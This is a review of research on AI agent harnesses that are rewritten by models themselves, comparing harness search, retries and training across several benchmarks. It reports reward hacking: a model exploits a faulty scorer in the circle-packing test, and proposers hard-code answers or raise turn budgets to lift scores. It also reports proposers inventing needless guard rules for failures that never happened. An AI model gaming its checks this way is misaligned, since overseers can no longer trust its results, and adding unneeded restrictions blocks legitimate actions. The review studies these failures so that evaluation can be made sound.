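On this task's test set, Qwen3-8B scored 87.0% with its final harness, up from 59.4% with five fixed examples in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.8% with the harness found by Meta-Harness. So a small model matched a much larger one without a separate proposer, but on only one of the three classification tasks in the Meta-Harness experiment, the one with by far the highest scores.

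HASE can also repair the program that scores its answers. In one test, the model had to pack circles into a square, and the experimenters supplied a faulty scorer that did not check for overlaps or for circles outside the square. The model exploited this and scored 35.46, while an outside evaluator that it could not edit scored the same answer zero. The mismatch became a test case, and the model added the missing checks. Later it exploited a tolerance that was too loose, and a second repair fixed that too. The final solution scored 2.635983, equal to the result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. The outside evaluator was essential because without it the model could have raised its score by weakening the local scorer further.

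A second geometry problem allows a direct comparison between changing the harness alone and changing the weights too. With the scorer repaired but the weights frozen, the score levelled off at 0.0219, whereas with training it reached 0.0361. Luo and colleagues report one trajectory for each condition, so part of the difference may be luck.

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a stronger outside model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read GPT-OSS-120B's results after each run and decided whether to rewrite that model's harness or train its weights. On all three tasks, Sonnet began with the harness and switched to training when progress stalled.

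| Task and measure | First harness | After harness changes | After training as well |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| GPU program (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene-expression data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues, most of whom work at SIA's developer, Hexo Labs, conclude that harness changes organise how an agent works, while training gives it subject knowledge that no harness can supply. The GPU task fits this account best. Harness changes made the program 1.14 times as fast, and training, which taught the model design patterns for a particular chip, made it 14 times as fast.

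The other two tasks are less convincing. On the gene data, training led the model to add two lines of code that remove negative values and round the rest to whole numbers. A harness could easily include those lines, but the harness search missed them. On the criminal charges, the paper says that the scripts written during training ran against the test split. If the rewards came from those runs, the model was trained on the test data, and 70.1% is not a fair estimate for new cases. The comparison also lacks a run with training alone, so it doesn't show whether the harness changes still helped once the weights had changed.

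The paper also warns that because the harness and the weights adapt to the same verifier and to each other, the pair may do well on that verifier but fail after a small change to either one.

### Whether stronger models still need this code

Much harness code makes up for a model's weaknesses, which suggests that better models will need less of it, and several results are consistent with this. Claude models gained under 3 points on SWE-bench in the study by Lin and colleagues, and Xu notes that Meta-Harness helped Claude Haiku 4.5 more than Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. A generated check against stopping too early helped Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the stronger Gemini 4 Argon did not stop too early even without the check.

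Harness code that a model no longer needs may also hurt performance. *Beyond the Model* (2026) separately tested the parts of a small software engineering harness. Structured tools and subagents for specific jobs improved performance, while context compression and general-purpose subagents could lower it. How much a harness helped depended on the model's ability and the type of task.

The opposing argument is that a harness also supplies things that even the best model can't have by itself. Lehmann and Vahdati name new tools, lasting memory and the coordination of several model calls. They cite GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which were 38.3 in a simple harness and 100 in harnesses that people helped to develop. Some of that gap may come from designers adapting their harnesses to the public games, but it is still large enough to show that a model's score in a simple harness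 can badly understate what the model can do.

Most of these comparisons involve different models, which differ in many ways besides strength. Harness-R1 offers a cleaner comparison because it also strengthened the same task agent by training it directly on the tasks. That raised the agent's average success from 44.3% to 59.2%. Patches from a new engineer trained for the stronger agent then raised the average to 64.2%.

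| Environment | Gain from patches before training the agent | Gain after training the agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| ALFWorld | +12.6 | +12.8 |
| WebShop | +11.0 | +0.4 |
| DBBench | +4.3 | +2.0 |

In WebShop, training the agent removed almost all of the benefit of the patches. In ALFWorld, training raised the agent's score from 40.6% to 71.2%, and the agent still gained as much from a new harness as it had before training. The new patches were written for the failures that remained after training, so this result is no reason to keep old harness code when the model changes. Developers would have to retest the old code with the new model, remove the parts that no longer help and look for new failures to fix.

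## What the gains consist of

If a new harness raises an agent's pass rate from 40% to 50%, the agent may be solving tasks it could not solve before, or succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve some of the time. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) calls the first kind of gain expansion and the second elicitation.

A user who gets one attempt and can't check the answer benefits equally from elicitation and expansion. A user with a good test suite can get much of the benefit of elicitation by running the old harness several times and keeping an attempt that passes. Systems that learn from their own successful runs depend more on expansion, because they need successes on tasks they could not solve before.

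### Estimating pass@k

Pass@1 cannot separate the two kinds of gain, but pass@k can if experimenters run every task many times. They make *n* attempts at a task, count the *c* successes, and calculate how likely a random selection of *k* of those attempts is to include at least one success:

```
pass@k = average over tasks of  [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]
```

*C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is therefore the chance that all *k* selected attempts failed. Here is an invented example with four tasks and ten attempts at each:

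| Harness | Successes on the four tasks | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@10 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Old | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20% | 38% | 53% | 100% |
| New | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the old harness, 56 of the 120 possible selections of three attempts contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The new harness more than doubles the success rate of a single attempt, but it can no longer solve two of the four tasks. The old harness is therefore better for anyone who can make at least three attempts and recognise a correct answer.

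Whether a task counts as "out of reach" depends on how many attempts the agent gets. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

### Mostly reliability on fixed inputs

Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness searches with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer and up to 40 candidates per search. They then ran the starting harness and the selected one 64 or 128 times on every test task. As a stronger reference, they also ran the starting harness with either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning.

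Three of their tests reused the classification tasks from the Meta-Harness paper, where the model receives a fixed text to label. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64 in per cent.

| Task | GPT-OSS-20B, starting harness | GPT-OSS-20B, optimised harness | GPT-OSS-120B, starting harness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Criminal charges (LawBench) | 18.9 / 53.0 | 44.0 / 56.0 | 28.0 / 60.0 |
| Symptoms | 82.1 / 95.8 | 84.7 / 94.8 | 85.1 / 95.8 |
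| Molecules | 6.3 / 28.0 | 9.6 / 32.0 | 16.9 / 35.0 |

On LawBench, the small model with the optimised harness leads the large model by 16.05 points with one attempt. The lead is gone by the eleventh attempt, and with 64 attempts the small model trails by 4 points.

With the starting harness, the small model solved 53 of the 100 LawBench cases at least once. With the optimised harness, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 cases solved with both harnesses account for 21.02 of the 25.14 points gained at pass@1, so most of the gain is elicitation, meaning that the model more reliably solved cases it could already solve.

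The seven new cases contribute 4.64 points, which means the model now solves them in about two attempts out of three on average. With the starting harness it failed all 64 attempts on each, so luck alone does not explain the change. On the molecule task, the model also solved seven new cases, but in fewer than 3% of attempts, so it may well have been barely able to solve them before.

Pass@64 is also a flawed measure of ability, because guessing can inflate it. Random guessing among the 22 possible diagnoses would get about 95% of the symptom cases right at least once in 64 attempts, as much as any of the three systems achieved. The symptom scores at 64 attempts are therefore not evidence of diagnostic ability. Guessing is much less of a problem on LawBench and the molecule task, where the model has to compose an answer instead of picking a label.

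The starting harness also selects new examples for the prompt at every attempt, so the model gets more varied inputs and more chances of an occasional success. When Kim and colleagues prepared the optimised harness's memory once and reused it, pass@1 on LawBench hardly changed, but pass@64 fell from 56 to 53, the starting harness's score.

The searches favour reliability because they select harnesses by average success. In one search on question answering, the candidate with the best pass@1 did not have the best pass@128. A search that rewarded first successes on unsolved tasks, which Kim and colleagues suggest as future work, might find different harnesses.

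### New information brings new tasks within reach

A harness can do more when it influences what the model sees. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several encyclopedia articles. The starting harness searches once, has the model write a second query, searches again and answers from summaries of the results. One question required the model to find an article about the film producer George Litto. With the starting harness, Qwen3-8B restated the question as its second query, never found the article in 128 attempts, and answered that the sources did not mention the producer.

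The optimised harness had the model search for the name it had just identified. The model reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Running the old harness more often would probably not have helped, because it kept sending nearly the same query. Both harnesses had the same limits on model calls, searches and articles, so extra resources do not explain the difference.

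Some overall results also point to expansion. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised harness solved 89.0% of questions at least once in 128 attempts, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B solved 85.3% with the starting harness.

The gains were smaller on the hardest tasks. On the hard parts of HotpotQA and AppWorld, no selected harness beat the stronger reference at any number of attempts. The table shows how many hard tasks each system solved at least once in 128 attempts. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

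| System | HotpotQA, hard | AppWorld, hard |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Original model, starting harness | 29 of 41 | 52 of 63 |
| Original model, optimised harnesses | 29 to 30 | 56 to 58 |
| Stronger reference, starting harness | 32 | 58 |

The AppWorld harnesses did make four to six hard tasks solvable for the model, as many as extra reasoning did in the best case. On HotpotQA, the reference leads by only two or three questions. But all 40 candidates from one search scored below it on the hard questions, so the search's choice of candidate does not fully explain the gap.

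Kim and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions. Pass@1 on hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32-billion-parameter reference. Pass@128 stayed at 73.2%, so even this search improved only reliability.

A gain can also come from the format of the answer. Under HotpotQA's exact-match rule, "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". Qwen3-32B lost so many points this way that it scored below Qwen3-8B. Kim and colleagues therefore accepted correct answers inside longer sentences. On AppWorld, they also did not penalize an unrequested answer if everything else was right.

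### Trying again instead

A harness search runs the agent hundreds or thousands of times, and those runs could instead go into more attempts at the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two uses of runs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method had five attempts per task and started with the same simple harness. The search used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which revises a harness from traces, with the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere switched off.

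The table gives averages, in per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The first column covers the case where the methods had no test results and each had to settle on one answer. The second gives pass@5 when the methods could use test results.

| Method | No test results | pass@5 with test results |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
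| AHE, one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In the first experiment, a single attempt with the starting harness scored 68.2%, so AHE made no improvement without test results. Five plain attempts gained 4 points when the model chose the best one itself. With test results, five successive versions of the AHE harness together solved fewer tasks than five runs of the unchanged harness. Most of that shortfall came from GPT-5.4 mini, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better with AHE. Doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 did not give AHE an advantage.

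These numbers don't fully reflect one advantage of a better harness over retries. Retries take extra compute on every new task, and the user needs a way to recognise the correct attempt. After one search, a better harness can improve every later attempt, but only if the improvement carries over to new tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested this by searching on 45 tasks, using 10 others to choose a version and scoring that version on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs per task and three models, the standard error of the average difference is nearly 5 points if all attempts are independent, so the test could have missed a gain as large as the 5 points Xu measured on held-out tasks. But the result rules out gains close to the 20 points that some searches report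 on small test sets.

When the harness was edited separately for each task, most edits stored facts about that task. For a task that involved compiling a verified C compiler, for example, the new harness specified the exact version of a supporting program to install. Such facts save time on the next attempt at the same task but are of little use on other tasks.

The same study found large gains in long games. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Wang and colleagues started from a well-engineered harness and let the model revise it during each game. The average score of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. When the models could change only their written memory, their scores rose only to 59.3 and 25.9, so the tools they wrote made a large difference. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and called them about 130 times.

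In one game, Terra with memory alone cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared symbols on the screen, and Terra cleared all six levels in 256 actions. As in the George Litto example, the new code gave the model information it had failed to extract before.

Each method had a budget of 2,000 actions in these games, and calls to the model's own analysis tools did not count, so the comparison is equal in game moves but not in tokens or computing time. The gains were smaller on five other games, where both methods had 12 hours: Opus's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. Each harness was also written for a single game, so the results support adapting a harness during a long task but do not show that a reusable harness would help in other games.

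### The SWE-bench Lite experiment

Shah and Kathrotia of Google compared harness search against retries on 60 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench benchmark. The search used 12 bugs for development and 8 for validation, all from the mathematics library SymPy. The test set had another 20 bugs from SymPy and 20 from the web framework Django. The starting harness was 142 lines long.

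All searches used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the task agent. Shah and Kathrotia then ran the resulting harnesses unchanged with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

| Method | Flash: bugs solved | Flash: tokens per bug | Argon: bugs solved | Argon: tokens per bug |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 | 114,800 | 4 of 40 | 140,400 |
| Best of three attempts | 2 of 40 | 237,600 | – | – |
| Prompt rules only | 1 of 40 | 60,500 | 6 of 40 | 143,900 |
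| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 of 40 | 451,600 | 12 of 40 | 284,700 |
| Gated edits, one part at a time | 16 of 40 | 46,700 | 15 of 40 | 64,800 |

Retrying did not help because most attempts failed by running out of turns. However, the method ranked the three patches without the hidden tests, so "best of three", unlike pass@3, may have missed a correct patch.

The new code let Flash fix bugs that it could rarely or never fix before. The obstacle was in the starting harness, so Flash may have been capable of these fixes all along, even though the result looks like expansion. How to interpret a reported expansion therefore depends on the quality of the starting harness.

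Forty bugs are enough to establish the main result, because the gap between 2 and 16 solved bugs is about four standard errors. The sample is too small to measure the new success rate precisely, since 16 of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 55%. It is also too small to rank the two code searches. Even Argon's three-bug lead with the gated harness is smaller than its standard error of more than four bugs, so the claim that compact code transfers better to a stronger model needs a larger test.

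The difference in token use is much clearer. One run with the unrestricted harness used more than 2.8 million tokens, but even excluding that run, the average would be about 390,000, more than eight times that of the gated harness. The experiment can't show how much the outcome depends on the particular search, because the paper reports only one search per method. With eight bugs in the validation set, one lucky run changes the score by 12.5 points. Both test projects are also well-known Python libraries, so the results may not apply to other kinds of software.

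### Overfitting to the search benchmark

A harness can overfit to the tasks used in the search, and also to the benchmark as a whole. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark do not reveal overfitting to the benchmark, because they have the same document types, tools and grading rules. *RRSI* (Xia, Han et al., 2026) therefore also tested evolved harnesses on other benchmarks.

They ran each search on 120 legal tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. They then tested the final harness on 40 new legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents). All methods started with the same harness and had the same number of candidates. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the average score on the other three benchmarks.

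| Method | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved results on new legal tasks, so the gains did not come only from memorising the tasks used in the search. The gains largely disappeared on other kinds of work, except with RRSI.

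The final harnesses suggest why. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word working method that closely followed the legal benchmark's grading scheme, with headings for citations, severity and recommended fixes. TTHE had accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, about 1,000 of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. On other work, such instructions take up context without helping. RRSI had accepted only four of 32 candidate edits. They made the agent check its coverage before finishing, then read back the file it had written and look for missing values and similar gaps.

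RRSI (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement) leaves every part of the harness editable but restricts the search in several ways:

- The number of separate edits in one candidate falls during the search, from three to one in the legal experiment. Early candidates can combine several ideas, while later results are easier to attribute to one change.
- The proposer sees which earlier ideas failed. If progress stalls, it has to try parts of the harness that it has not yet changed.
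- Before any test run, a language model reads the changed code and rejects names, values or answers specific to the benchmark.
- The experimenters run the unchanged starting harness repeatedly to see how much its score varies. A candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than this margin.
- A candidate that uses more tokens has to justify them with a higher score, and parts that bring no gain for several rounds become targets for deletion.

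For gains larger than the noise margin, the token rule is:

```
growth in tokens ≤ β0 + β1 · gain in score
```

In the coding experiment, the rule allowed 10% more tokens plus 25% for each additional success. One candidate had seven more successes in 178 attempts, so it could use up to 10 + 7 × 25 = 185% more tokens. It used 130% more and passed. The rule allows large increases in token use for large gains, but it stops a search from achieving small gains through ever longer runs.

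Without any of these restrictions, the search reached 92.8% on its own tasks but only 40.3% on the other benchmarks, and its harness used 3.80 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.42 million. Restricting only the proposals raised the score on the other benchmarks to 41.0%, and restricting only the selection raised it to 41.9%, so both restrictions seem to contribute.

A second RRSI search reached 43.7% on the other benchmarks, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. The confidence intervals for RRSI's gains on the three benchmarks all exclude zero. Xia and colleagues do not give intervals for the competing methods, so TTHE's apparent loss could be noise. Language models graded most of this work, so RRSI may have learned to produce whatever they score highly. But it also gained 4.3 points on an engineering benchmark graded by simulators.

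In programming, much less of the gain carried over. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose by 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench, where the search ran, but by only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Kim and colleagues found an example of overfitting that is visible in the code. Their classification harness used a prompt that allowed several answers whenever there were at least 30 possible labels and their average length was short. This suited criminal cases with more than one charge. But the rule also applied to Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that each have one correct label. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, the model answered with two labels and was wrong. In eight attempts, the harness covered 80.1% of Banking77 questions, compared with 91.1% for the starting harness.

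A search can also learn from faults in the benchmark itself. Yusen Hu's thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) found no consistent gain from accumulated written advice on Toolathlon, a varied benchmark of tool use. Hu then examined 74 tasks, chosen because agents often failed them. All 74 had problems with the benchmark, and only 35 also showed a clear fault in the agent. Because of how Hu chose the tasks, they don't show how common such problems are in the whole benchmark. But a proposer that treats every failure as the agent's fault would try to fix many parts of the agent that already work.

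### What a fair comparison has to report

Shah and Kathrotia propose reporting standards that address most of these problems. The untouched test tasks should preferably come from a different benchmark. Experimenters should compare the new harness with retries in the old one, giving both the same total computation and access to test results. They should report the cost of both the search and later use, and test at least two models of different families or sizes.

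Token use should be reported per attempted task and per solved task. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, prompt rules used about half as many tokens per attempted bug as the starting harness, but they solved only one bug. They therefore used 2.4 million tokens per solved bug, compared with about 117,000 for the gated edits.

The table shows how the four main studies in this section compare on these points.

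| Study | Untouched test tasks | Comparison with retries | Search effort | Models used in searches |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Equal number of attempts | Up to 40 candidates per search | Three |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, in one of the terminal experiments | Equal attempts, not counting the cost of edits | Five or ten rounds | Three on terminal tasks |
| Shah and Kathrotia | Yes | Three attempts, with about half the rewrite's tokens per bug | 24 to 100 runs | One, plus a transfer test |
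| Xia and colleagues | Yes, on other benchmarks | None | 32 candidates in the legal search | Two in programming, one elsewhere |

The missing comparison with retries matters most for RRSI, which has the best evidence of improvement on other benchmarks. Its legal harness uses 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting harness, and some of the gain may come from that extra work. The search also adds to the token count. Testing 32 candidates twice on each of 120 tasks takes 7,680 attempts, or roughly 15 billion tokens at about 2 million per attempt. Part of that budget could instead go to retries or a stronger model.

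Shah and Kathrotia also recommend switching off each accepted change in turn to see whether it still helps. They did not run this test in their own experiment, so how much each change contributed remains unclear.

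## How self-written harnesses become hard to predict

If nobody retests accepted edits, a harness can collect rules that do nothing, rules whose purpose nobody remembers, and pieces of code that interfere with one another. Each may have looked sensible when the proposer wrote it.

### Rules for failures that never happened

A proposer whose job is to repair failures may see one where there is none. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested this with a board game in which the right response was to change nothing. (This group is separate from the one that compared harness search with retries, whose first author is also called Wang.)

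The proposer reads the records of twelve games, with every move labeled legal or illegal, and then chooses from four pieces of code. One repairs malformed moves, one only adds a note, one blocks moves off the board, and one blocks "special-rule violations". The last targets illegal castling, which cannot occur in this game unless the experimenters insert it by hand. Each of five models made twelve choices for every set of records.

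| Game records and instruction | Runs that switched on the special-rule guard |
| :- | :- |
| A real violation | 60 of 60 |
| Legal moves without any pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves, with a square that repeats in some games | 15 of 60 |
| The same, plus a sentence stating that the rules are complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same, with an instruction that does not presuppose failures | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves with other patterns, such as a shared column | 0 of 180 |

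In the 15 runs, the proposers' typical explanation was that repeated moves to one position probably broke a special rule. Chess has a repetition rule, but this game does not. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never made the mistake.

A loop can accept such a rule even when the instruction is neutral. In a second experiment, the proposers could add guards over four rounds but never remove them. When the loop kept every edit that did not lower the score, the needless guard was in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. Two models accounted for 10 of those 11. When the loop kept only edits that raised the score, the guard still got into 2 harnesses because the proposer had put it in the same edit as a real repair.

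Requiring evidence solved the problem. A third loop credited a guard only if the proposer cited a game in which the failure had occurred and the guard prevented it. None of the 60 harnesses acquired the needless guard, and all 60 acquired the real repairs. But in these games, a program could check every cited violation exactly. In ordinary work, a test log shows that a run failed, but often not why.

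Many systems instead look for repeated evidence. *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different tasks support each proposed change and prioritizes the ten changes with the most support. The published ablations do not isolate this ranking, so its effect is unknown. The ranking might not have helped in the board game, where the harmless repetition appeared in several games, because recurrence is useful evidence only if what recurs is a failure.

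The phantom guard did no harm in the experiment because it never blocked a legal move. In a working harness, a needless rule takes up space in the model's input and may block a legitimate action. The Self-Harness gate can accept such a rule if a test run happens to go well by chance.

### Instructions that nobody deletes

Even a rule that was added for a good reason can remain after that reason is gone. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 software repositories. The instructions came from files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents read as standing instructions and which people or agents may maintain. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

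About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed in a wholesale rewrite, a single change that deleted at least three quarters of the file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per change before the rewrite and 4.8% per change after it.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding a rule is easy, while deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. Suppose two rules both make an agent run the tests. Deleting either one alone has no visible effect, so both look unnecessary, but deleting both causes failures. Testing every combination of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion trials. The records fit this account, because an instruction became less likely to be deleted as it aged. If outdated requirements were driving the deletions, older instructions should have been more likely to be deleted.

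The proposed remedy is to add a comment beside each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it. Only the next maintainer sees these comments, not the model doing the task. To test this, Chakrabarti hid the instructions for writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as using a word exactly five times, and had a model reconstruct the instructions from noisy reports of what had failed. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211% larger than the original instructions, and prompts with comments were 1.4% larger.

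Both kinds of prompt met only 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with 86% for the original instructions. The comments kept the prompts short but didn't make them good. They also left more excess length when the maintainer was a stronger model. In a shorter test, Claude Opus 5 wrote 6.7 times as many instructions as the original had, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1.7 times as many. Comments shortened Opus's prompts the most, but these were still more than three times the original size.

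Old rules matter because agents obey them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to use `print()` for progress messages. It described the code when someone wrote it, and it still acts as a command after the code has changed. Claude Code tells the model that the contents of the instruction file override default behaviour. The model sees the current code only as tool output, and only if the agent opens the right file.

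Harnesses do not always keep growing. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a company platform whose rules increased from 5 to 18 in three weeks and stayed at 18 in the fourth, though that is a short observation period. Vendors also delete text from their own harnesses. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the requests that coding agents send to their models grew over successive versions in four agents and shrank in OpenCode. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool and cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380.

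RRSI limits growth by deleting parts that bring no gain, but its results don't show how much the deletions contributed. A program that removes unused code may delete code that recovers from a rare fault, because that code will seldom run in a small sample of tasks. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend triggering the fault on purpose before deciding that the code is useless.

### Edits that work alone and fail together

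Suppose a proposer makes two edits to the harness of the agent that repairs date handling. The first shortens long command output. The second stops the agent from finishing while a test is failing.

```
def shorten(output):                     # edit A: save space
    lines = output.split("\n")
    if len(lines) <= 40:
        return output
    return "\n".join(lines[:20] + ["..."] + lines[-20:])

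def may_stop(history):                   # edit B: check before stopping
    return "FAILED" not in last_test_output(history)
```

The agent's test run prints 200 lines, and line 90 shows that the leap-year test failed. With edit B alone, the history contains all 200 lines, so the check finds the failure and sends the agent back to work. With both edits, the harness cuts lines 21 to 180 before it stores the output, so the check finds no failure and lets the agent submit a wrong repair.

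Suppose a search starts with a seed harness that solves 40 of 100 tasks. Edit A alone solves 46 because six more runs fit into the context window. Edit B alone solves 47 because seven agents that had ignored a failing test now fix the fault. If the gains added up, the combined harness would solve 53. But if the failure was in the middle of a long log in all seven runs, the combined harness solves only 46.

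Nothing crashes, and both functions run on every task, so HarnessBank's requirement that new code execute at least once would not find the problem. The check should read the full output before the filter shortens it, or use the test program's status code. A developer could find the fault by giving the whole harness a long log with a failure in the middle and checking whether it keeps running.

Such tests are uncommon. Shah and Kathrotia cite software audits of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in the code that deals with the model. Even full coverage would not be enough in this example, because separate tests of `shorten` and `may_stop` would run every line and pass.

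Wu and colleagues measured what happens when a search edits many parts at once. They divided Terminus-2, a harness for command-line tasks, into five modules: the agent loop, tool use, the handling of new output, the management of older context, and the decision to stop. A model revises each module separately, starting from the same seed, and a final round combines the five results and checks for conflicts. They compared this method with searches of about the same total length that could edit all the modules together or the whole undivided harness.

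The table shows the results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three runs per task. The counts follow from the reported percentages.

| Harness | Successful runs (of 267) | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Steps per run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Seed | 127 | 52 | 27 | 34.7 |
| All modules edited together | 118 | 55 | 22 | 44.3 |
| Whole harness, no modules | 124 | 57 | 22 | 29.0 |
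| One module at a time, then merged | 140 | 58 | 32 | 35.6 |

Editing all modules together lowered the number of successful runs by nine, which could easily be chance. More interestingly, the resulting harness was less consistent. Compared with the seed, it solved more tasks at least once but fewer on every attempt, so a user would find it harder to predict whether a given attempt would work. It differed from the merged harness by 22 successful runs, which is nearly two standard errors if all runs were independent.

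The results of testing each edit separately did not predict the merged result either. Alone, each module added five to eight successes, 31 in total, but the merged harness added only 13. Some of the edits probably helped with the same tasks. The new output module alone cut the average run from 34.7 steps to 22.5, but that saving disappeared after the merge.

Editing one module at a time is a promising remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Meta-Harness and AHE, which do not separate the modules, reached 132 and 133 successful runs on the same tasks with a matched budget, slightly above the seed. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the complete rewrite did about as well as the module-by-module search. Their seed harness was so limited that almost any competent rewrite would have improved it, whereas Terminus-2 already worked reasonably well, so a rewrite could do more harm.

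### Answers and budgets in the code

Because a harness is a program, a proposer can write the answer to a task directly into it. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which an evolutionary search given only a few visible tests produced lookup tables that passed all of those tests and failed completely on hidden inputs. Less obvious versions include a rule triggered by a particular keyword, or a chain of retries that suits one benchmark. A developer who reads only the score has no warning that the harness will behave differently on the next task.

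A proposer may also raise a harness's score by letting it use more turns or tokens. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the unrestricted rewrite raised the turn limit from 12 to 28, which helps explain its high token use. That search had no rule against the change. The search with a gate limited each task to 110,000 tokens, and a program can measure and enforce that limit without judging the proposer's reasons.

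Hard-coded answers are more difficult to exclude. In ModularRSI, every change must pass three checks: a test that the code loads and fits the rest of the system, a review for solutions specific to one task, and a trial run on two tasks. The model that writes the changes also reviews them, so it may miss its own mistakes. The final harness succeeded in 140 runs with the three checks and 129 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

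Wu and colleagues also kept the benchmarks out of the search. They built 2,000 new tasks from other sources and used 120 for each search, so a memorised answer could not have raised the final score. A harness developed on terminal tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 75.8%. Keeping the benchmarks separate protects the measurement better than a review does, although a harness can still contain useless special cases for the search tasks.

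### A new model in an old harness

An edit made in response to one model's habits may not suit the model that replaces it. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four human-built harnesses. The table shows how many of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks three of the models each solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 7 |
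| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | 7 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 18 |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and trails it by 19 in Pi. Each score comes from one run per task, so the five-task lead may be luck. The 24-task swing between OpenHands and Pi is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

The run records suggest how this happens. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. Self-written harnesses often contain this kind of loop breaker. The one in OpenHands ended 55 runs across the study's three benchmarks, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly left out a required part of an edit command. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but made the same malformed call four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. Kimi solved that task with the same design in Pi and openJiuwen.

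Pi has the opposite weakness. Its shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs ended up waiting for a command that never returned. GPT does well in Pi because it sets its own time limits on most commands. A developer who switched from GPT to another model would discover a fault that was already in the harness.

Changing the harness can also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 banking cases in five harnesses. Qwen3.8-flash-next complied with the conduct rules in 93.6% of cases, the best of the four models, when a second step reviewed its answers. It complied in 82.1%, the worst of the four, when it had to search for the policy itself. Another model's compliance hardly changed between harnesses. The overall evidence that models respond differently to harness changes falls just short of statistical significance.

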